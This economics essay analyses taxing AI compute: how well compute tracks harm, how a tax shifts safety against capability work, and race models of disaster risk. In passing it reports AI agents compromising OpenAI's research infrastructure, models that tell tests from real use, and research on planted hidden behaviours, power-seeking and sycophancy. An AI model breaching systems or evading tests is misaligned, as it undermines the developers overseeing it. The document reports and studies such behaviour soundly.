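Jacobsen and colleagues applied this to cars. American fuel-economy rules in effect tax each model on the petrol it burns per mile, but a car's lifetime carbon dioxide emissions also depend on how far people drive it before scrapping it. Using odometer readings from California's emissions tests, the researchers compared fuel economy with lifetime emissions and found an R² of 0.29. So a tax based on fuel economy achieves only 29% of the benefit of one that also accounts for how long each model lasts. The figure was 18% for cars alone and 12% for trucks alone. Although fuel economy directly affects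 emissions, most of the variation in lifetime emissions comes from differences in how far the vehicles are driven.

Suppose five AI developers each run 20 projects a year. The numbers in this table are invented, and harm is the expected average per project, in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Compute per project | Harm | Tax based on compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a small biology model | 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
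| Weather forecaster | 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Mid-sized lab with few safeguards | 3 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Large, careful lab | 4 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Large, careless lab | 5 | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The best-fitting tax is $2 million per project plus $1 million per unit of compute. Its squared errors add up to 30. Average harm is $5 million, and the squared differences from that average add up to 40. So R² is 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

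Suppose each developer drops one project for every $1 million of tax per project. The loss from a wrong tax is then half the squared error, with both measured in millions of dollars. A uniform tax of $5 million per project loses $20 million a year compared with the ideal tax, and the tax based on compute loses $15 million. Using compute to set the rates therefore gains $5 million of a possible $20 million, the same 25%.

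A tax based on compute can remove most of the loss even when R² is low. In this example, the loss with no tax is $82.5 million a year, and the tax removes $67.5 million of it. Most of that gain comes from making AI projects pay for the average harm they do, which a uniform tax would also achieve. The government must know roughly what the average harm is to capture that gain. A pure compute tax has no fixed charge per project, so it fits the harm less well. The best one here is about $1.55 million per unit, and it gains 16% of the possible $20 million instead of 25%.

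The result probably overstates the benefit of a compute tax in other ways too. Jacobsen and colleagues show that R² can overstate the benefit when buyers mostly switch between products with similar amounts of the taxed quantity. That seems likely in AI, where someone unhappy with one leading model usually tries another.

A more serious problem is that the harm from an AI project depends on the lab's safety work. Under the compute-based tax, the large, careful lab runs 14 projects. If it cuts its safety work so that each project does $1 million more harm, the extra harm is $14 million, nearly three times the $5 million gained by using compute to set the rates.

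### What more compute predicts

Nobody has data on real harms for this calculation, but there is good evidence that more training compute produces more capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, after adjusting for developer and release date.

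Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among the major developers. Much of the rest came from techniques particular to one company or one model. Even within a single company, some models used compute about 41 times more efficiently than others. Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to it.

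These percentages are based on test scores, but a tax designer needs the R² between compute and harm. Two equally capable models can differ greatly in their safeguards and in who has access to them.

The shape of the relationship also matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b reflects how efficient the training method is. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount of capability. A flat tax per operation charges ten times as much for that increase. The tax matches the danger only if each equal step in capability makes a model ten times as dangerous. It might, but no one has shown that it does.

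The evidence that capable models are more dangerous is weaker, though the reasoning is plausible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the companies that spend the most on compute usually discover new abilities first, and that this should hold for harmful abilities too. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in general-purpose models that need a lot of compute. This forecast is based on a conceptual model, not measurements.

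One finding suggests that compute could remain a good guide to risk for longer than its critics expect. Training methods keep improving, so developers can achieve more with the same compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help most at large scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, developers with little compute gained much less than the headline figures imply. The estimate relies on extrapolation, so it justifies caution about those figures but doesn't replace them.

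### Dangers that need little compute

Once somebody has built a system with a certain ability, others can reproduce that ability with far less compute. Mertens and colleagues looked at a modest MMLU-Pro score that the best models had reached by January 2023. Over about two years, the compute needed to reach it fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by nearly 8,000 when smaller developers were included. Pilz and colleagues argue that compute still matters at the frontier because better methods let more developers reach old abilities and also help the biggest spenders reach new ones. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to who will first reach a dangerous ability, but a poor one to who can reproduce it later.

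Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the second problem worse. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open model that could solve fewer than 1% of the problems in a test of school mathematics. Training on the worked answers of leading commercial models raised its score to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On a harder test, the model reached 12% to 16% with worked answers, compared with 11% with final answers alone. Distillation seems to pass on easier skills better than harder ones, at least to a model this small.

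Distillation also takes very little compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a mid-sized model from scratch would take 1.2 million hours of chip time, while the distilled version took about 622 hours. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a 25% tax adds $900,000 to the cost of the original and less than $500 to the cost of the copy. The company that trained the original has paid tax on its own compute, but that tax does nothing to discourage copying.

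Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that existing schemes for metering compute would still leave people enough compute to carry out several kinds of campaign that harm society. Lowering the limits would catch many ordinary business and academic projects, because they use similar amounts. A tax has the same problem, because a rate high enough to deter a small but determined attacker would be more than a university department could afford.

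Training compute also predicts a model's capabilities less well than it used to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a model can become more capable by working longer on each answer, without extra training. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts the size of a training run as a rough measure of danger for now, but expects much of the future danger to come from running models and from further training after the initial run.

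Much of this criticism is about legal thresholds for training compute, and a tax on all compute would partly avoid it. If a model runs longer to produce an answer, it uses more chip time and its owner pays more tax. But the same tax rate applies to a chatbot helping with homework, and further training can take so little compute that the tax on it hardly matters.

### Taxing an input to almost everything

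Plenty of heavy computing is harmless. In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging. A compute tax raises the cost of all four. His main objection comes from a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should avoid taxing what firms buy to make other things, so that firms can produce as efficiently as possible, and should tax the final products instead.

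Suppose a drug company can screen a set of molecules with either $100 of compute or $110 of laboratory work. Without a tax, it chooses compute. A 20% compute tax raises the cost of compute to $120, so the company switches to laboratory work. The government collects nothing, and the screening now uses $10 more of society's resources.

The usual reply is that taxes meant to correct a harm are an exception. Suppose $100 of compute also imposed $20 of expected harm on other people. Its full cost would then be $120, making the laboratory the cheaper option, and the tax would lead the company to choose it. Albrecht cites Pigou's principle but distrusts arguments from externalities, because people can assert whatever harm or benefit suits them. He also thinks compute may benefit outsiders, for example through inventions that build on it, which would be a reason to subsidise it.

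Fullerton and colleagues show that the exception still holds in an economy that already has other taxes. In their central case, a unit of emissions does 30 cents of damage, and raising another dollar by taxing wages costs the economy $1.25. The best emissions tax is then 0.30 ÷ 1.25, or 24 cents per unit, which is less than the full damage but still far above zero.

The exception justifies taxing compute only to the extent that the compute does harm. If the drug company's molecules pose no danger, the right corrective tax on its computing is zero, and Albrecht's objection fully applies. A flat compute tax charges the drug company and the careless AI lab at the same rate, so the strength of the reply to Diamond and Mirrlees depends on how well the tax targets harmful compute.

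### When harm is hard to measure

A poorly aimed tax may still be the best one available. Smulders and Vollebergh divide the effect of an environmental tax on welfare into three parts:

welfare = private welfare − cost of running the tax − damage from pollution

A tax on emissions usually does better on private welfare, because it lets each firm choose the cheapest way to pollute less. But it can cost more to run, and the cost tends to rise with the number of taxpayers, the variety of their equipment and the difficulty of measuring what they emit. It also rises with the tax rate, since a bigger bill gives people more reason to cheat. A fuel tax can avoid much of this expense because officials can collect it from a few distributors instead of every user. Smulders and Vollebergh conclude that the better choice varies from case to case, and that a mixture of the two taxes is sometimes best.

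Compute does well by these standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are accepted methods for measuring training compute, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A limit on compute doesn't require anyone to foresee them. Data on how people use a model after its release might be a better guide to risk, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that such data may be difficult to collect.

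Fullerton and colleagues explain that a government that can't monitor every chimney can still measure an industry's average emissions once, use that average to set the tax rate, and from then on count only units of output. Nobody has measured the average risk per unit of compute, so even if officials counted every chip, they would have no sound basis for choosing a tax of 5% over one of 50%.

The nearest substitute for measuring harm is testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks these tests as more accurate than training compute or general benchmarks, but also more expensive. Researchers could calculate an R² between the test results and compute across many models. The figure would be rough, since it would leave out safeguards and any dangers the tests don't cover. But it would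 show whether compute is closer to the car ratings' 29% or to the near-perfect match between carbon in fuel and carbon in smoke.

The California report concludes that if governments use training compute thresholds at all, the thresholds may work best as a first filter to pick out developers that deserve a closer look. A filter doesn't need compute to track risk nearly as closely as a tax does. A developer whose large, harmless project is wrongly flagged can carry on after an inspection, but under a flat tax it would keep paying for every hour of chip time, however well the inspection went. If officials are going to test the largest models anyway, they will soon know more about each model's risk than they could learn from its compute bill, but a flat tax makes no use of that knowledge.

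## Predicting which work a developer cuts

A flat compute tax raises the cost of work that relies on chips by a larger percentage than the cost of work that relies on people. A developer owes a lot of tax on a training run but almost none when a researcher spends a month reading a model's answers and sorting its failures. If safety work relies more on people than capability work does, the tax makes safety work relatively cheaper, and a developer may do more of it for each unit of capability work. If safety work relies more on chips, the tax has the opposite effect.

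### What the tax adds to each kind of work

Take one developer with no rivals and only two inputs, people and compute. Suppose a unit of safety work, such as a full set of tests on a new model, takes some researcher-days and some chip-hours:

unit cost = (wage × researcher-days) + (price of compute × chip-hours)

The compute share is the part of the unit cost that goes on chip-hours. When the price of compute rises by a fraction t, the wage bill stays the same and the chip bill grows by t. Measured against the old unit cost, the increase is

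rise in unit cost = compute share × t

where t is the price rise that reaches the developer.

Suppose compute makes up 80% of the cost of capability work and 40% of the cost of safety work, and the price of compute rises by 25%. Capability work that cost $100 now costs $120, and safety work that cost $100 now costs $110. Safety work has become about 8% cheaper relative to capability work (110/120 ≈ 0.92).

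If the two shares are equal, both costs rise by the same percentage, and the tax gives the developer no reason to change the balance between safety and capability work. Models of AI races in which compute is the only input cannot show such a change, because both shares are 100%. Swapping the shares in the example makes safety 9% more expensive relative to capability.

A small tax barely changes relative costs. Virginia's electricity tax adds about 0.9% to the cost of compute, so even if compute made up 80% of the cost of capability work and 40% of the cost of safety work, the tax would make safety work less than 0.4% cheaper relative to capability work.

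### From relative costs to cuts

How a developer responds to relative costs depends on how willing it is to trade one kind of work for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, here written σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of safety to capability work when their relative cost changes by 1%. In the example,

new ratio ÷ old ratio = (1.20 ÷ 1.10)^σ

The table gives the result for a developer with a fixed $100 million budget, $10 million of which went to safety before the tax. It also includes two rules that ignore relative costs.

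| How the developer decides | Safety work | Capability work | Safety per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the two in fixed proportion (σ = 0) | −16% | −16% | No change |
| Keeps spending on each the same (σ = 1) | −9% | −17% | +9% |
| Switches readily (σ = 3) | +6% | −18% | +30% |
| Does a required amount of safety work | No change | −18% | +21% |
| Cuts safety first | −100% | −7% | −100% |

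Safety work falls in absolute terms unless σ is above about 2.2 or something else keeps it from falling. The tax makes each dollar of the safety budget buy less, and the developer must be very willing to substitute safety work for capability work before extra spending makes up for that. Less safety work can still be an improvement if capability work falls further. In the earlier example of a dangerous ability and a safeguard each ten months away, a developer that kept its spending constant would have the safeguard at eleven months and the ability at twelve.

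A safety team with a fixed dollar budget corresponds to the σ = 1 row. A team guaranteed a set amount of testing is better protected, because its budget rises with its costs. Written guarantees of this kind are becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most of these commitments are voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

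Safety and capability work are complements when one is of little use without the other, as when a developer won't train or release a model until it has passed certain checks. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its new Astra class of models went to testing safety and security improvements. This happened because managers decided that capability work couldn't continue without the safety work, not because the price of compute changed. As long as they keep to that decision, a compute tax would slow both.

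A rule that singles out one kind of work may mostly shift compute to other work, as happened next at OpenAI. On 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, Astra's allocation of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell 59%, while the allocation to other models rose 17%. About 85% of the capacity Astra lost went to the other models. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

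Developers can evidently move compute between neighbouring projects within days. A tax on all compute would leave no untaxed project to move it to, so the 85% figure doesn't apply to such a tax. The figures also don't separate safety from capability work among the other models. They do suggest that a developer that has already paid for its chips will find a use for them.

### Why a company pays for safety at all

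The "cuts safety first" row assumes that the developer gains nothing from safety work in the short run. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains why a company interested only in profit would pay for some of it anyway. In the paper's model, one AI provider sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty.

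The provider moves first and chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms decide how much safety training to add, then compete for customers. A firm pays for safety because accidents cost it money. The provider doesn't bear those costs in the main version of the model, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer system because the system is worth more to the firms. The provider captures only part of that extra value, so it may do too little safety training even to maximise the industry's total profit.

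When the firms do some of the safety training themselves, the total amount of safety data is

safety data = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of each additional piece of safety data, including the training that uses it. The term b stands for the cost of accidents that more safety training could prevent, and A for how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, which grows with its sales. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data increases.

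In this formula, a compute tax reduces safety training in two ways. It raises λ, because safety training uses chips, and it lowers A, because each chatbot answer costs more to produce, which reduces sales. In Tsoy's results, raising the cost of running the model or of safety data never increases the combined safety investment of the provider and the firms.

Firms cut their use of safety data by a smaller percentage than its cost rises. When β is 1, the formula becomes a square root. If a tax then makes safety data 10% more expensive, firms use 4.7% less of it and spend 4.9% more on it in total. If the tax also reduces sales by 5%, they use 7.1% less. Preventable accidents per use then rise by 7.6%, so even with 5% fewer uses, the total number of accidents rises by about 2%.

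These incentives protect some kinds of safety work much better than others. Tsoy covers frequent, fairly small accidents such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risk. Customers complain to a company when its chatbot gives bad answers, but not when it neglects research on whether a future model might deceive its developers. So a profit-seeking developer under pressure from a tax would probably protect the safety work its customers can see. The research most relevant to catastrophic risk seems closer to the bottom row of the table.

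### How much of each kind of work is compute

The 80% and 40% in the example are invented, and the real shares are hard to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects what outsiders know about spending on AI research and development, including an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for most of the other two thirds, and most of the work is capability work, the compute share of capability work is closer to 65% than 80%. A 25% rise in the price of compute would then add about 16% to the cost of capability work.

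Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate these shares without seeing a company's accounts. If a developer gets as much research as it can for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research output grows when that input grows by 1%. If 1% more compute yields 0.65% more research, compute should make up 65% of spending. Otherwise, the developer could get more research by shifting money to whichever input produced more per dollar. If a developer misjudges how productive its inputs are, its spending shares will reflect its beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

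They propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Asking safety and capability managers separately would give a rough estimate of the two shares a tax designer needs. The manager of a team that tests finished models might say that more chips would help a great deal, while the manager of a team of theorists might say they would hardly help.

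Compute's share of the cost varies widely between kinds of safety work. Tsoy lists several ways of getting safety data, including paying people to label a model's answers, having another AI system judge them, and asking testers to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the cost of human labelling is wages, but if an AI judge replaces the labellers, nearly all of the cost is compute. The cost of running a second model to monitor the first is also almost entirely compute once engineers have built the system. A compute tax would therefore shift safety work towards human labelling and away from automatic monitoring, whether or not that makes AI safer.

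Testing probably needs more compute than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release. Models can also become more capable by working longer on each answer, so a tester needs compute for those longer answers.

The easiest way to check which kind of work has the higher compute share may be to compare safety teams' share of the research staff with their share of the research compute. If their share of the compute is smaller, and safety and capability researchers earn similar salaries, capability work has the higher compute share. In the example, a capability team spends $4 on compute for every $1 on people, and a safety team spends about 67 cents. If safety teams made up 10% of the staff, they would use less than 2% of the compute. If they used 10% of the compute instead, both kinds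 of work would have the same compute share and the tax wouldn't favour either.

Headcounts like the one in Olson's column give only one of those percentages. A small safety staff might mean that the company neglects safety, or that its safety work relies on compute. A compute tax would shift the balance of work in opposite directions at those two companies.

A low compute share doesn't necessarily mean that a compute tax would do little harm to safety research. A safety team may have a low share because managers give it fewer chips than it wants. The tax would add little to such a team's costs, but the experiments it can run may be the ones it needs most, and losing a few of them could do more damage than the share suggests. Spending shares don't equal elasticities in this case, because the developer isn't giving the team the mix of inputs that would produce the most safety.

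### Replacing compute with people

A developer can reduce the effect of the tax by hiring more people and using fewer chips. For example, its researchers could design experiments more carefully and so run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute people for compute. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

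Their main specification gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to people, a company uses about 2.6% less compute per employee. If that estimate is right, people and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then used the number of experiments near the size of the best models as the input. This may be the relevant measure, because as the best models grow, a researcher needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Chips became much cheaper over the period, but the cost of each of these large experiments rose faster than wages. With this definition, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that a developer couldn't make up for lost experiments with people at all.

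Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and they admit this could badly distort the lower estimate. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

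How easily people can replace compute has little effect on how much the tax raises the cost of research. If compute is 80% of costs and its price rises by 25%, capability work costs 20% more if people can't replace compute and 18.7% more if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. The difference in chip use is much larger. On a fixed budget, the developer uses 17% less compute in the inflexible case and 26% less in the flexible one, but research output falls by about 17% and 16% respectively. A government that judged the tax by the fall in chip use would wrongly conclude that it slowed research much more in the flexible case.

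The flexible case could also hurt safety through the job market. If wages stayed the same, the developer in this example would want 31% more capability researchers. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so it would probably raise salaries or move people from safety teams. Safety work relies more on people in the example, so higher wages would hurt it more, and its 8% advantage would disappear if salaries rose by 25% along with the price of compute. In the inflexible case, the developer wants 17% fewer capability researchers, and some of those it no longer needs could move into safety work.

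Capability researchers may also find it easier than safety testers to avoid part of the tax, because they can often try a new training method on a small model and extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second specification. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, the same compute supports a thousand times as many. A safety tester who has to find out whether a particular large model will help build a weapon, however, must run that model. The resulting change in relative costs would probably be modest, given the small difference between 20% and 18.7%.

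### When AI agents do the research

Researchers' work increasingly uses compute because of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments. In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used just over $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median at $2,400, which is two doublings in about three months or less. Before that, usage had been growing at least that fast, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

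By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every working day of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't divide these figures between safety and capability research, but it expects automated researchers to do both.

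If safety researchers use agents as heavily as capability researchers do, their work loses much of its protection from a compute tax. Suppose every researcher costs $4,000 a day, and experiments use $2,700 of compute a day for a safety researcher and $16,000 for a capability researcher. These invented figures give the compute shares of 40% and 80% used earlier. The next table adds the same amount of agent use to both and again raises the price of compute by 25%.

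| Agent use per researcher per day | Rise in cost, safety | Rise in cost, capability | Safety becomes relatively cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| $600 | 11% | 20% | 7% |
| $2,400 | 14% | 21% | 5% |
| $23,000 | 22% | 23% | 1% |

Capability work hardly changes because compute already made up most of its cost. Safety work changes a great deal, and at the usage level of OpenAI's heaviest users, the tax affects both almost equally. The table shows this happening somewhat too soon, since OpenAI presumably spends less to run an agent than it charges customers. If its cost is half the price, usage must double again before each row applies, which would take about a month at the recent growth rate.

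Agents can make safety research cheaper even after the tax, if they raise productivity enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the AI testing organisation METR in which technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. In the example, a day's worth of safety work costs $6,700 without agents. Adding $2,400 of agents raises the daily cost to $9,100, but if output doubles, the original amount of work costs $4,550. The tax raises that to about $5,190, still well below $6,700.

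At 1.4 times the output, the same work costs $6,500 with agents and $6,700 without, so agents are slightly cheaper. With the tax, it costs about $7,410 with agents and $7,375 without, so the safety team would save money by not using them. A compute tax could therefore delay the automation of safety research where agents are only slightly more cost-effective than people working alone. It would delay similar uses of agents in capability research too. However, self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the real gains may fall outside this range.

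As AI automates research, compute's share of research spending could rise for years and then level off well short of 100%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a large set of complementary tasks, each done either by people or by compute running automated researchers. As AI improves, fewer tasks require people, which pushes the compute share up. But a given amount of compute also does more research, and because the tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. A growing part of the money may then go to the people who do them.

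The effect of a compute tax depends partly on which kind of research is automated first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. Much capability work fits this description, because a test score or running time shows whether an idea worked. Some safety work does too, such as searching for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It is much harder to measure whether a model is honest or just good at appearing honest. If people remain essential to research on honesty while agents take over more capability work, a compute tax will continue to favour safety, perhaps more than it does now.

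A compute tax could also make safety work more expensive relative to capability work. Suppose agents eventually do nearly all safety research and compute makes up 90% of its cost, while compute's share of capability work stays at 80% because companies still pay for scarce human judgement about which ideas to scale up. A 25% rise in the price of compute would then raise the relative cost of safety work by about 2%, unless the government exempted the safety agents' compute. This relative change is small, but the cost of safety work itself would rise by 22.5%, more than twice the increase the tax would have caused when people did most of the work.

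## Adding rivals: how a price rise changes safety in a race

Rivals give a developer an extra reason to protect its capability work. If it trains a weaker model to save on a compute tax, a competitor may release a stronger one and take its customers. But a tax that applies to both makes the competitor cut back too, so neither has to fall behind. Whether the race gets safer depends on what each developer does with the compute it can still afford, and on whether weaker systems are easier to make safe.

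*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which developers race for a prize, buy compute at a price that a government or supplier can influence, and split it between capability work and safety work. Because compute is the only input, a price rise doesn't change the cost of safety work relative to capability work. Any change in safety must therefore come from the race itself or from the way safety and capability interact.

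### Two developers and one prize

Jensen and colleagues call the result of capability work "performance". It follows a power law:

p = B × Xp^β

where Xp is the compute a developer spends on capability work and B is how productive that work is. The exponent β is the percentage by which performance rises when capability compute rises by 1%. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance.

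Safety depends on two things, the compute spent on it and how powerful the system is:

s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ

where Xs is safety compute and A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α is the percentage by which safety rises when safety compute rises by 1%. The exponent θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same. If θ is 0, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety. A negative θ means that better systems are also safer, which might happen where customers refuse to buy anything unsafe, as with self-driving cars.

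The quantity s is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance, and in general the chance is s ÷ (1 + s). In the main version of the model, either developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins the race, so the chance that neither does is

σ = s1 ÷ (1 + s1) × s2 ÷ (1 + s2)

If two developers are each 75% safe, σ is only 56%, because either one can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also study a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

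Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so q1 = p1 ÷ (p1 + p2). The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount d. With compute at price r, the first developer's expected payoff is

u1 = σ × q1 − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs1 + Xp1)

Both developers choose their spending at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

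Under this payoff, a race can produce too little safety because a developer that makes a disaster less likely protects a prize that its rival may win. If the two are evenly matched, half of the benefit goes to the rival, while the developer pays the whole cost.

### When a higher price helps

Suppose a price change leads both developers to multiply both kinds of compute by the same factor c. Performance changes by a factor of c^β, so

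new safety = old safety × c^α ÷ c^(θβ) = old safety × c^(α − θβ)

A price rise makes c less than 1. If α is larger than θβ, doing less safety work reduces safety more than building weaker systems increases it, so safety falls. If θβ is larger, safety rises. Dividing by β gives Jensen and colleagues' Claim 1, which states that when developers are identical, a higher price raises the chance of avoiding disaster exactly when θ is greater than α/β. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the formal claim, the scaling equation and the abstract all agree with the derivation here.

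If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Halving all compute then multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71 when θ is 0, leaves them unchanged when θ is 1, and multiplies them by 1.41 when θ is 2. If safety work responds less to compute than capability work does, for example with α at 0.3 and β at 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.6, so a tax is more likely to help.

Developers needn't cut both kinds of work equally, so the scaling argument alone doesn't prove the claim. For two identical developers it is possible to solve for what they actually do. Each buys compute until the last unit is worth just what it costs. When d is 0, that gives

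r × Xs = σ × α ÷ (2 × (1 + s))

r × Xp = σ × β × (1/4 − θ ÷ (2 × (1 + s)))

The left-hand sides are the amounts spent on safety and on capability. In the second equation, 1/4 reflects how higher performance improves the chance of winning, and the next term is the damage that higher performance does to safety. When we substitute these amounts into the formula for s, the price appears only in the factor r^(θβ − α). The exponent is zero when θ equals α/β, so the price has no effect at that value.

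### A worked case

Jensen and colleagues present the effect as a graph. The figures below aren't from their paper but come from solving the two equations above for α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 0. The odds s then satisfy

θ = 0: (1 + s)^3 = 25 ÷ r

θ = 1: s^2 × (s − 1) = 200

θ = 2: s^4 × (s − 3)^2 = 1,600 × r × (1 + s)^3

| θ | Chance of no disaster, price 1 | Price 1.25 | Price 2 | Cut in safety compute when the price doubles | Cut in capability compute |
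|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.433 | 0.399 | 0.324 | 53% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 57% | 46% |

Doubling the price raises the chance of disaster from 57% to 68% when θ is 0 and lowers it from 12.4% to 10.4% when θ is 2. The harm in the first case is about five times the benefit in the second, though that ratio depends on the numbers chosen. Only comparisons along a row are informative. Safety is higher in the lower rows because performance is well below 1 in these units, so dividing by a higher power of it makes s larger. The difference between rows is therefore not evidence that AI is safer when safety is harder to achieve.

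The last two columns show that a regulator who judged a tax only by the ratio of safety to capability work could get its effect on safety backwards. When θ is 0, developers cut capability compute by more than safety compute, so the ratio rises from 68 units of safety per 100 of capability to 86. Yet disaster becomes more likely, because capability does no harm at that value of θ and there is less safety work in total. When θ is 2, the ratio falls from 17 per 100 to 14, but disaster becomes less likely because the systems are weaker.

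A loss from disaster doesn't change the condition in Claim 1. If d is 1, a developer loses as much in a disaster as it would gain by winning. The chance of no disaster at θ = 0 then starts higher, at 0.58, and doubling the price lowers it to 0.49.

All of these changes result from very large price rises. A 0.9% rise, about what Virginia's electricity tax adds to the cost of compute, changes the chance of no disaster by 0.13 percentage points when θ is 0 and by about 0.03 points when θ is 2.

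### Evidence on whether safety gets harder

Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risk, but researchers can test the condition in Claim 1 on smaller problems. To keep s constant as capability compute grows, a developer must increase safety compute in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If that exponent is above 1, safety needs a growing share of all compute and a price rise helps. If it is below 1, safety needs a shrinking share and a price rise hurts.

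*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured something close to this exponent. It examined how much compute it takes to bring a particular failure below a fixed rate, and how fast that amount grows with model size. For one failure, Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of small open models that another team had trained to resist attacks. For the others, Canale added small corrective updates to Qwen2.5 models, using the same training method at every size.

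| Failure to correct | Largest model (parameters) | Exponent | Effect of a price rise if Claim 1 applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that attackers can fool | 2.6 billion | 0.60 | Less safety |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | Less safety |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 72 billion | 0.48 | Less safety |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user states) | 72 billion | 0.89 | Unclear |
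| A planted hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger | 14 billion | No estimate | Unclear |

In the Pythia models, the compute needed to resist attacks fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest, so this kind of safety takes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The interval for the sycophancy estimate runs from 0.52 to 1.27, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

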